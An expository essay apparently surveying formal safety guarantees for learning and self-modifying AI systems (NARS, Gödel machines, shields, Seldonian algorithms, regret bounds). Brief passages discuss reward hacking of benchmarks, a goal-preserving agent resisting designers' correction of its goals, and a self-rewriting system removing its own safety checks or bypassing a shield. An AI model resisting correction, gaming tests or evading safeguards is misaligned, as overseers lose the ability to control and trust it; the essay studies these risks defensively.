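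A designer could instead change the architecture to keep the original goals in a separate list that learning can't alter. The control routine could then give them a fixed share of the working cycles. AIKR doesn't rule this out, because a short list takes up little memory and the system can reserve a fixed share of its time. Wang's point about resources applies to remembering the origins of thousands of derived goals, which a designer could leave out. In the greenhouse, a protected parent goal would keep producing evidence about the vents, so the system would have a much better chance of correcting its mistake.

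This preserves the goal, but it doesn't ensure that the system pursues it well. A NARS that has never experienced summer may close the vents on the first hot day, even if its goal of caring for the plants is permanent. As Wang told Muehlhauser, a system can do damage through ignorance even if everyone agrees on its goals. Muehlhauser's prediction about the video game avoids this problem by assuming a machine with plenty of knowledge and resources, which a system under AIKR can't be assumed to have.

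### When an agent would choose to keep its goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument for goal preservation into a theorem. In their model, an agent has a utility function, which assigns each situation a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent acts on the world and chooses the utility function or the policy (its rule for choosing actions) that it will use next. It discounts the future by a factor γ, so a utility of 1 received t steps from now counts as γᵗ.

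They give the example of an agent that earns reward by playing chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. The illustrative numbers in the following table assume that γ = 0.9, that proper play earns an average of 0.6 per move, and that an agent with the new utility function plays carelessly and earns 0.1. A constant utility of r per move is then worth 10r in total.

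| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that its policy won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for the change in its policy | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may do so by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it foresees that a successor with a different goal would play bad chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. An agent therefore needs more than intelligence to preserve its goals. It has to foresee the effects of changing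 itself and judge them by its present goals.

The theorem doesn't cover the kind of change that happened in the greenhouse. Everitt and colleagues count a learning algorithm as a single policy from histories to actions, even though its response to a given situation changes as it learns. By that definition, a NARS that has forgotten all its original goals has not modified itself. The theorem is about an agent that chooses a new goal, whereas NARS loses goals through its ordinary working cycle.

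The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens without that assumption. They let an agent choose actions that fall short of the best by up to ε, and found that the value lost after t steps can be as high as

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at first, 0.07 at step 20 and 1.7 at step 50. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have achieved. This happens because discounting makes a large, distant loss look tiny today, so an agent that tolerates tiny losses may accept a change to itself that will be ruinous later.

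Imperfect knowledge was less harmful in this model. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01, it can lose at most 0.2, however long it runs. Under AIKR, a system has neither perfect knowledge nor perfect optimization, and in this model the imperfect optimization is what can destroy the original goal. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do so badly. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, so goal preservation can't provide one for agents of this kind.

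Philosophers have also questioned whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that it doesn't. An agent can do everything a goal requires until it gives the goal up, and afterwards it no longer has that goal, so it need never fail to pursue a goal it has. A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal then and pressing the button is a necessary means to it.

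The critic seems right about an agent that plans for the whole future by its present goal, as the realistic agent does. But Southan also makes a fair reply, that an AI may well keep its goals for other reasons, such as how people build it, and that he denies only that rationality alone ensures this. On either view, the designer has to build in how the agent evaluates its future.

Bostrom himself lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might want to make its promises believable, to satisfy others who care what its goals are, or to satisfy a goal about which goals to have. The fourth situation, storage cost, is the most relevant to a system with limited memory. If part of a goal takes up space and will rarely affect a decision, the agent has a reason to delete it. That part could be about a rare danger, and ONA's memory is also prone to lose knowledge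 of rare dangers.

Another disadvantage of protecting goals is that it also protects the mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers specified the first utility function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Muehlhauser told Wang that nobody yet knew how to tell a superintelligent machine to do what people want. If so, foreseeing which goals a machine will pursue helps us spot danger but doesn't make the machine safe.

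### Rewriting only after a proof

Other researchers would have the system prove that a change is good before making it. The best-known design is the Gödel machine (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*), a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the rewards. It looks for a proof of a statement of this form:

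expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is.

When the machine finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. If it leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

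The same rule protects the machine's goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber as saying that the machine can rewrite its utility function only if it first proves the rewrite useful "according to the present utility function". Because this check is built in, goal-content integrity doesn't depend on the machine wanting to preserve its goals.

The guarantee covers rewrites, but not what the initial program does before the first one. If that program is a learning algorithm that damages its surroundings, and the machine never finds a useful proof, the damage continues. The proof also concerns expected utility, so it is only as good as the definition of utility. Schmidhuber states that the machine must also pass over any improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and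 a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones as well.

Some of Schmidhuber's axioms are harder to verify than others. A designer can describe a processor almost completely, so the hardware axioms are reasonable as long as nothing breaks. The reward axioms are partly definitions. The environment is much harder to describe. Schmidhuber allows the axioms to say as little as that it follows some computable probability distribution, which is a modest assumption but gives the proof searcher very little information. More specific axioms make proofs easier but are more likely to be false.

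A system can contain a proof searcher under AIKR, and Schmidhuber's definition of utility even accounts for the resources the search uses. But under AIKR, no one can count on the environment axioms being both true and detailed enough. A Gödel machine can revise its estimates within the set of environments that its axioms allow, but if the real environment lies outside that set, its proofs can be valid and still lead it to make a harmful change.

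### Replacing the proof with evidence

More recent designs are still called Gödel machines but no longer require a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets a coding program edit itself and judges the new versions by their score on a benchmark. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), this raised the score on a set of real software problems from 20 to 50 per cent. That gain is large, but it guarantees nothing about the next edit. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that gains measured at the end of a run don't show whether a particular edit addressed the failure that prompted it.

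A benchmark can also mislead. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that a fixed test exposes these systems to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the test was meant to measure. It proposes letting the evaluators improve along with the agents, while checking each new evaluator against known correct answers that no evaluator can influence. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that if an agent can keep enlarging the range of models it may turn into, some of them will do well on the available data by luck. A better test score is therefore not enough to show improvement unless that range stays limited relative to the amount of data.

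Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, recover part of the guarantee. Their system compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh test cases and adopts it only if the evidence passes a statistical test. If every test had a 5 per cent chance of accepting a version that is no better, a long series of tests would probably let one through. The designer therefore sets a limit δ for the whole series and allows attempt number k an error probability of

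δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.008 and the third about 0.004. The sum never exceeds 0.05 however many attempts there are, so the probability of ever adopting a version that is no better is at most 5 per cent.

The tests require more comparisons as the series goes on. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 9,500 paired comparisons are enough on the first attempt, and about 14,700 on the tenth, to give a 90 per cent chance of accepting a new version that is better by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other tests may need fewer. In one of their experiments, a program chose settings for a numerical method over 40 rounds. When it skipped these tests and adopted any change that looked good on eight quick comparisons, in 76.5 per cent of runs it adopted at least one change that was no improvement.

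This guarantee needs far less knowledge than Schmidhuber's, since nobody has to describe the environment in axioms. But it assumes that the distribution of test cases and the measure of success don't change. A system under AIKR has to accept tasks that nobody expected, so its future tasks may not resemble the test cases. Wu and colleagues say that the assumptions need to be re-examined if the distribution changes. They also forbid the system to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of its allowed error it has used.

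Wu and colleagues mention two later frameworks. Safe Harness, from September 2026, gives guarantees for runs of limited length and separates how hard it is to find improvements from how hard it is to certify them. SEA, from July 2026, puts similar tests inside a broader agent design. In SEA, the agent's own changes alter the data it later meets, and its safety under those conditions has not been proved. This case matters most for a system whose experience depends on its own actions.

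### Proving that the system is safe in a model of the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), propose proofs about a system's effects rather than its improvements. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out.

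Suppose the specification for the greenhouse is that the temperature must never exceed 35°C. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 0.5°C a minute while the vents are closed and doesn't rise while they are open. The designer puts a small fixed program between NARS and the vents. The program reads the temperature every minute, and whenever the reading is 34°C or more, it opens the vents and blocks any command to close them.

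If the temperature starts below 34°C, it can't rise by more than 0.5°C before the next reading. If that reading is 34°C or more, the vents open and the temperature stops rising, so it always stays below 34.5°C. The proof doesn't depend on anything NARS has learned, so it holds even if NARS has acquired a strong desire to keep the vents closed.

The proof covers only histories in which the greenhouse's behaviour matches the world model. The conclusion no longer follows if the air outside is 38°C, because opening the vents then warms the greenhouse, or if a vent jams or the thermometer fails. The proof also guarantees only what the specification mentions. The specification is incomplete, because NARS could leave the vents open in January and let the plants freeze without violating it.

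AIKR describes the position of the learning system. The designer may know much more, so AIKR is compatible with the knowledge used in this proof. An engineer can measure how fast a greenhouse warms up even if the NARS inside it lacks this information. But the impossibility argument also depends on the assumption that the designers don't fully know the environment, and this matters more as the system's reach grows. For a general assistant that talks to thousands of people, the world model would have to cover how people react to what it tells them, and the specification would have to define harm. Nobody has a model or definition of these things that is accurate enough for a strong proof.

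Andrew Dickson makes a similar criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof establishes facts about a model, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model well. We also can't measure the present state of the physical world in enough detail to apply such a model. This is a strong objection to a proof that a general system will never cause serious harm, but a much weaker one to proofs about a temperature or a speed. The statistical methods of 2025 and 2026 don't resolve the problem, because they improve how a system checks a claim but don't establish whether the test cases represent the world.

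### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes object to all such proposals by saying that mathematicians have proved program verification impossible. They usually have in mind Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

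To see why, suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given program will ever send the command to open a valve. For any program X that has nothing to do with valves, we could write a new program that runs X and then sends the command. The new program sends the command if and only if X finishes. The algorithm could therefore determine whether X finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

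The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but we can still prove things about a particular one. A program that contains no command for the valve, and no way of creating one, will never open it, and we can prove this by reading the code. An automatic checker can also be useful if it is allowed to answer "don't know". It approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. Programmers can then write programs in a style the checker can handle.

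(Strictly, the theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a checker could go through them all. But 1,000 bits of memory already have more than 10³⁰⁰ states, so this rarely helps.)

NARS is one particular program, so Rice's theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving things about its working cycle. But what NARS has learned can also work like a program. *Goal and Operation* says that Narsese can serve as a programming language, with the inference engine running whatever the system has stored. If we ignore the limit on memory, determining whether NARS will open the valve, given an arbitrary collection of beliefs and goals, may be as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program will.

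Web browser developers have the same problem. Browsers run code from strangers, and their developers can't work out in advance what every web page will do. But they can build the browser so that no page can read the user's files, and then try to prove that this holds for every page. A designer of NARS can likewise leave the contents of memory unspecified and look for properties that the working cycle preserves whatever those contents are.

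## The case for guaranteeing only what holds under every history

The impossibility argument is incomplete, because two histories can lead to different behaviours that still share a property. To rule out all guarantees, Bieger and colleagues would have to show that every property worth having fails under some history.

A chess program that learns from its games may play the same position differently next month, and nobody can foresee its moves. But if it chooses each move from a list that a fixed routine generates from the rules of chess, we can be sure that all its moves will be legal.

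A designer can look for properties that hold whatever the system experiences, without trying to predict its behaviour or fix its goals permanently. Wang's description of NARS is compatible with this approach. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, NARS is designed without assumptions about the content of its experience, but its built-in operations determine its basic actions and so, indirectly, the range of goals it can achieve.

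### Proof by invariant

An invariant is a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove that a property is an invariant, the designer checks that it is true in the initial state, then shows for each type of step that if the property is true before the step, it is still true afterwards. The property is therefore true after any number of steps in any order. NARS has only a few types of step but an unlimited number of possible histories, so this method lets the designer check each type of step instead of each history.

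Suppose NARS keeps its operations in a table, which initially contains a set O. We want to prove that it will never execute an operation outside O. At the start it has executed nothing, so the claim is true. Most steps of the working cycle only select, combine or store sentences. When NARS executes an operation, it looks up its name in the table and runs the code stored there. If the table still contains exactly O, the operation is in O.

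But the table may have changed, since NARS can accept new operations while it runs. The designer therefore has to prove the stronger invariant that the table contains exactly O and every operation executed so far is in O. Each step preserves this invariant if no step can write to the table. To ensure that, the designer has to remove the feature for adding operations and check that no operation in O can alter the table or the program. An operation that writes files, for instance, might overwrite the program's own code.

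With these precautions, the result holds for every history. NARS may learn that bribery works and derive the goal of paying someone, but if O contains no way to make a payment, nothing it learns will add one. Designers can use the same method to prove limits on time and memory, as well as some properties of the inference rules.

### Harmful combinations of permitted operations

An office assistant might have two useful operations, one for reading customer records and another for sending emails. If it reads the records and then emails them to a stranger, it has done serious harm using only permitted operations. Checking each operation separately won't reveal this, and checking every sequence soon becomes impossible, because ten operations already allow ten billion sequences of ten steps.

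The designer can exclude some combinations of actions with another invariant. The program could set a marker when the assistant first reads a customer record, never clear it, and refuse to send emails while it is set. We can then prove that the assistant never sends an email after reading a record, whatever its history. But reading even one record permanently stops the assistant from sending emails.

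This works because we can recognize the dangerous combination from the operations alone. In other cases we also need to know the state of the world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, because after a certain point no action can save it. A filter that checked only the immediate result of each action would react too late.

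### Shields

A shield is a filter that blocks an agent's unsafe actions and lets it choose among the rest. The small program that controlled the greenhouse vents in the earlier example was a simple shield. Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to compute shields automatically for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The agent controls the inlet valve. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the agent must leave the valve in each position for at least three seconds.

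If the agent opens the valve when the tank holds 95 litres, up to 6 litres may flow in before the agent can close it again, and the tank may overflow. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

To find these limits, the algorithm needs a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. From these it builds a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows and the agent then chooses an action. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The algorithm finds the set W of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that lead to a state in W.

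The proof again uses an invariant, namely that the system stays in W. The system starts in W. From any state in W, whatever move the environment makes, at least one action keeps the system in W, and the shield permits only such actions. The agent therefore never breaks the specification and never runs out of permitted actions. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so it would also apply to NARS.

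Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulations, including a car driving around a block, robots on a grid and an Atari submarine game. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. The shielded agents also learned faster in most of the tests, though the shield made no difference to performance in the submarine game. The shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may still choose unsafe actions that the shield has always replaced.

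The shield is guaranteed to work only in environments that fit the model, so the game counts any behaviour the model excludes as a win for the agent. If a fault lets 5 litres a second into the tank, the proof no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues regard the need for some model as the main disadvantage of their method, but argue it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

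### Learning the model from data

When the environment's probabilities are unknown, the designer can estimate them from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that treating these estimates as exact can break the safety limit. They instead compute a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst value in the range.

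Suppose the specification allows a 5 per cent chance of a violation. One action leads either to a completely safe state or to a dangerous one, where even the best behaviour carries a 30 per cent risk of a violation. The estimated probability of reaching the dangerous state, based on the data, is 0.14, with a range of 0.08 to 0.20.

At the estimated probability of 0.14, the risk is 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.042, so a shield that used the estimate would permit the action. But if the true probability is 0.19, the risk is 0.057, which is above the limit. The robust shield uses the worst case, 0.20, and gets a risk of 0.06, so it doesn't let the agent choose the action with certainty. It could let the agent choose it with probability 5/6 if the alternative is completely safe. If more data narrow the range to between 0.12 and 0.16, the worst-case risk falls to 0.048 and the shield permits the action.

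Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits every policy that is safe in the worst case, and no others. The guarantee about the real environment holds with high confidence, not certainty, because there is a small chance that the data were misleading. It also requires that the real probabilities stay the same.

Other methods make different assumptions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield while the agent learns, but it assumes that the environment doesn't change and that the designer knows its possible states and transitions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also learns the dynamics, and it switches to a safe backup policy when necessary. Its lower bound on the probability of staying safe relies on regularity assumptions, roughly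 that the dynamics are smooth enough for a Gaussian process to model.

Some methods learn to estimate the risk of each action directly, without a model of the dynamics. In *ProSh* (2025), the guarantee depends on how accurate this estimate is, and the theory covers only environments where the same action in the same state always has the same result. *RECREG* (2026) offers a similar mode with a proof that it eventually converges, but an agent can do damage before then. All these methods require the designer to know less in advance, but each still depends on an assumption about the environment or the quality of what the agent has learned.

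### Testing what a learner returns

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, apply a safety test to the result of learning. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure g, which is positive if a solution behaves unacceptably, and a maximum error probability δ. The algorithm has to satisfy

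Pr(g(a(X)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where X is the training data and a(X) is the solution that algorithm a returns. The algorithm uses one part of the data to find a promising candidate and the other part to calculate an upper bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution.

Suppose the user accepts harm in at most 5 per cent of cases and sets δ = 0.05. A candidate causes harm in 2 per cent of m test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the statistical tools that Thomas and colleagues use, gives an upper bound on the true rate of

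0.02 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With 500 test cases the bound is about 0.075, so the algorithm rejects the candidate even though it did well. With 2,000 cases the bound is about 0.047 and the candidate passes. An approved candidate may still cause harm in up to 5 per cent of cases. The other 5 per cent, δ, is the chance that the algorithm approves a candidate that exceeds this limit.

Thomas and colleagues used entrance-exam scores to predict the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95 per cent probability.

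Another experiment concerned insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a treatment in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues present these results as a proof of principle and don't recommend the treatments for clinical use.

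Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the method to small language models. They trained a separate model to score how harmful a response is, and accepted a language model only if its average harm score passed the safety test. With δ = 0.1, their algorithm returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. This supports the theory, since a true failure rate of 10 per cent would produce such a result only 4 per cent of the time. But "unsafe" here is defined by the harm scores, which can be wrong about what harms people.

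This guarantee, like the statistical tests for self-modifying systems, requires future cases to resemble the test data, which a system under AIKR can't assume. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may learn to rephrase harmful requests, and that requests rare in training may become common.

The test covers only the solution that the algorithm returned, but NARS changes its memory in every working cycle, so the operator would have to freeze NARS after the test or keep testing it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate one that another algorithm has already trained. Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't deal with undesirable behaviour that the user didn't anticipate.

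### Regret bounds

We can also prove something about a learner's performance without assuming that the future resembles the past. Suppose a learner has N advisers. In each round, it divides a total weight of 1 among them and then sees each adviser's loss, a number between 0 and 1. The learner's own loss is the weighted average of these losses. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single adviser.

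The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997, gives each adviser a weight proportional to exp(−ηL). Here L is the adviser's total loss so far, and η is a learning rate that determines how quickly the learner shifts its trust. With η = √(8 ln N / T), as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) explains, Hedge guarantees that

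regret ≤ √((T ln N) / 2).

For 10 advisers and 10,000 rounds, the limit on regret is about 107, or 0.011 a round. Mourtada and Gaïffas note in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) that such a limit assumes only that losses stay within their range. It holds even if an adversary chooses every loss to make the regret as large as possible.

One way to prove this is with an invariant. Let S be the average of exp(−ηL) over all the advisers. After every round t,

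learner's total loss ≤ −(ln S)/η + ηt/8.

Both sides start at 0, and whatever losses arrive, the left side never grows by more than the right. Because S is at least 1/N times the best adviser's term, the right side is at most that adviser's total loss plus (ln N)/η + ηt/8. With the chosen η, the last two terms sum to the regret bound after T rounds.

The designer must know T in advance to choose this η. For a system with no planned end, Mourtada and Gaïffas describe a version whose learning rate falls over time. Its regret is at most √(T ln N) at every T, which is about 152 in the same example.

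The bound covers every sequence of losses, but it compares the learner only with its advisers. If all ten advisers have a loss of 0.9 in each of 10,000 rounds, the learner has a total loss of 9,000 and a regret of zero. If all their advice is harmful, the learner can satisfy the bound while doing harm in every round.

The comparison also becomes misleading when the learner's actions change what happens later. Suppose a greenhouse controller kills all the plants on the first day. Every adviser then does equally badly for the rest of the year, so the controller's regret is low. But an adviser who would have kept the plants alive would have done much better.

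*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) proposes measuring "policy regret" instead, which accounts for how the environment would have reacted to other choices. It proves that a learner that observes only the results of its own actions can't, in general, make its average policy regret approach zero. It can if the environment reacts only to a limited number of recent rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes a similar assumption about opponents who react to the learner's latest policies. Dead plants don't fit this assumption, because they stay dead however long ago the mistake was.

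Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study irreparable mistakes. They multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round to get the overall chance of avoiding it, which shows why a low average loss isn't enough. With a 0.011 chance of catastrophe in each round, the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is practically zero.

One paper models an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. It also proves that the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often, provided that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn and that advice for one situation works almost as well in similar ones.

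*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that such algorithms achieve this by adjusting their settings to the length of the run, which is awkward for a system with no planned end. The result also covers only histories in which a mentor is available, and the agent is only about as safe as that mentor.

### Harm depends on the situation

Someone who agrees with Bieger and colleagues can accept all these proofs and still object that they don't address the main problem. Suppose NARS closes the greenhouse vents and turns on the heater, which saves the plants in January but kills them in July. The operations are the same in both months, so no invariant about operations alone can permit them in January and exclude them in July.

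The designer has to use the temperature to tell the two cases apart, so the guarantee depends on a thermometer and a model of the greenhouse, as the earlier proof about the vents did. Shields have this limitation because they rely on a model, and Seldonian algorithms have a similar one because they rely on past data. Hedge avoids it by not guaranteeing any absolute limit on harm.

I think this objection is right about most kinds of harm, but limits on operations are still useful. A greenhouse controller that can only move vents and switch a heater can't empty anyone's bank account, regardless of what weather it has been exposed to. How much an invariant about operations protects people depends on what each operation can cause, so it is more valuable for a greenhouse controller than for a general assistant, whose messages can have effects that nobody can model well.

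Limits on operations also can't make a system act when it should. A NARS that does nothing never executes a forbidden operation, but the plants will still overheat if nobody opens the vents. A shield can force an action, as the water tank's does when the level is low, but only because its designer has a model of the tank.

### Systems that rewrite their own rules

Proofs by invariant assume that the types of step stay the same, as they do in NARS. If a system can rewrite its rules, the proof covers it only until the first rewrite, since the designer has shown only that the old rules preserve the invariant. For example, the system might speed itself up by removing the check that an operation is in the table, and its next operation might then be outside O.

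One solution is to put the safeguard where the system can't change it. A shield on a separate computer still works if the agent rewrites itself completely, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. This only holds if the agent cannot alter or bypass the shield. The operation table can go on the separate computer too.

Another solution is to allow a rewrite only after a proof that the new code preserves the invariant. The Gödel machine has a similar rule, but it requires a proof that the rewrite is useful. Proving that new code doesn't change the operation table should usually be easier, because the proof doesn't have to describe the environment. The invariant must also include the proof requirement. Otherwise, one rewrite could remove the requirement without changing the table, and the next could change the table without a proof.

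Replacing the program that checks the proofs is harder. The old checker would have to establish that the new one accepts only valid proofs and that their conclusions are true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the old checker can't in general establish this for a successor that reasons from equally strong axioms. The designer can avoid the problem by keeping the checker fixed, but then the system can't improve its checker.

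## Bounds on response time and memory

AIKR requires NARS to be finite and to work in real time. Hammer and Lofthouse therefore require each cycle of ONA to take "an approximately constant time", and have ONA forget things to stay within its memory. In computer science, constant time means that running time has a fixed limit, which may be large but doesn't grow with the data the program has accumulated.

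### ONA's operating cycle

ONA works on events, which are statements with a time attached, such as "the vents opened just now". It repeats six steps:

1. Take a fixed number of the highest-priority events from a queue.
2. Process new observations, and form links between events that follow one another.
3. Process new goals, and either execute an operation or derive subgoals.
4. Combine the selected events with beliefs from related, high-priority concepts to derive new events.
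5. Lower the priority of concepts and events.
6. Return the selected events to the queue with reduced priority.

The queue has a fixed capacity, like the concept memory, and when it is full ONA removes the event with the lowest priority. In *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, Hammer (2022) adds that the system should keep only a constant number of links to each outcome, removing the weakest. ONA finds concepts with a hash table, which calculates a storage position from the concept's name, so it doesn't have to search the whole memory.

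Step 4 is the hardest to limit, because an event may be related to a large part of memory. ONA raises or lowers a priority threshold to keep the number of selected concepts close to a target. The number can still exceed the target when conditions change suddenly.

Suppose the memory holds 1,000 concepts, the target is 50, ONA selects one event per cycle, and each combination takes at most 0.1 milliseconds. Step 4 then usually takes about 5 milliseconds. If a burst of input lifted every concept above the threshold, and all were related to the event, it could take up to 100 milliseconds. That is twenty times the usual figure, but it is still a constant because the memory can't hold more than 1,000 concepts. A designer who wanted a tighter bound could make the program stop after the first 50.

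### What a worst-case proof would need

To turn "approximately constant" into a proven maximum, the designer would also have to limit the size of terms. Narsese terms can contain other terms, and ONA takes longer to compare large ones. It discourages them by multiplying the priority of each derived event by

1 / log₂(1 + c),

where c is the number of nodes in the term when we draw it as a tree. But this penalty grows slowly, and a term with 1,023 nodes still keeps a tenth of its priority. A proof needs a size above which the program rejects a term. AIKR permits this, because it lets a system restrict the form of its input. The proof also needs a maximum length for the list of evidence that ONA attaches to each event, which it checks before an inference to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

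Looking up a concept in a hash table usually takes only a few steps. In the worst case, every concept hashes to the same position and the program has to check them all. The designer must either allow time for that or use a table with a better worst case. The number of inputs per cycle also needs a limit. If a thousand observations arrive at once, the program has to discard some or take longer.

The computer ONA runs on can still make its response time vary. An ordinary operating system can suspend ONA to run something else, and the same instruction takes longer when its data are not in the processor's fast memory. Adding processor threads doesn't necessarily help, because ONA currently gets slower with more than about four, according to Hammer and Lofthouse's instructions. The user can set the length of a cycle (the instructions use 10 milliseconds as an example), but this doesn't prove that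 the work always fits into that time.

Closing these gaps does not require knowing what the system will experience. A designer can therefore guarantee a maximum time per cycle for every history, as long as the hardware works as specified. The guarantee applies to a particular version of the program. Hammer notes that later versions of ONA replaced the component that built links from a window of recent events, and the part of the proof that covers that component would have to be redone for them.

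### Recovery after a busy period

Short cycles are of little use if the system spends them all on old tasks. ONA prevents this by repeatedly multiplying each event's priority by a durability factor below 1. Deriving new events can't reverse the decline, because Hammer and Lofthouse define a derived event's priority as its parent's priority multiplied by factors that never exceed 1.

If no input arrives, the highest priority in the queue can therefore only fall. With a durability of 0.9 per cycle, it is at most 0.9ⁿ after n cycles, which is about 0.12 after 20 cycles and less than 0.01 after 44. The proof is again by invariant, since every cycle preserves the limit. New input enters with a priority of 1, so it goes ahead of everything left over from the busy period.

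The argument assumes a quiet period. If five events arrive in every cycle and ONA selects only one, it can never select more than a fifth of them. Hammer describes removing most items from the queue as part of normal operation. Recovery also doesn't restore items ONA removed while it was busy, and an unanswered question loses priority along with everything else.

### A fast cycle, a prompt response and a correct response

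When people call a system real-time, they may have any of these promises in mind:

- Each cycle finishes within a stated time.
- The system gives some response to a task within a stated time.
- The system gives a correct response within a stated time.

Only the limit on each cycle follows from ONA's design. ONA may remove a question from the queue before finding an answer, and it doesn't have to choose an action in every cycle. A designer can ensure some response by adding a timer that reports "no answer yet" after 100 cycles, but that response may be useless. A timer that opened the greenhouse vents instead would help only in hot weather.

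No timer can ensure a correct response. If NARS has never received any information about whales, it can't work out whether they are fish, however long it runs. If its beliefs about whales are wrong, more time may only make it more confident of the wrong answer. We can often calculate how many steps an ordinary algorithm needs for any problem of a given size. *Memory and Control* denies that this kind of analysis applies to case-by-case problem solving. We can still measure how often NARS answers correctly in a given time.

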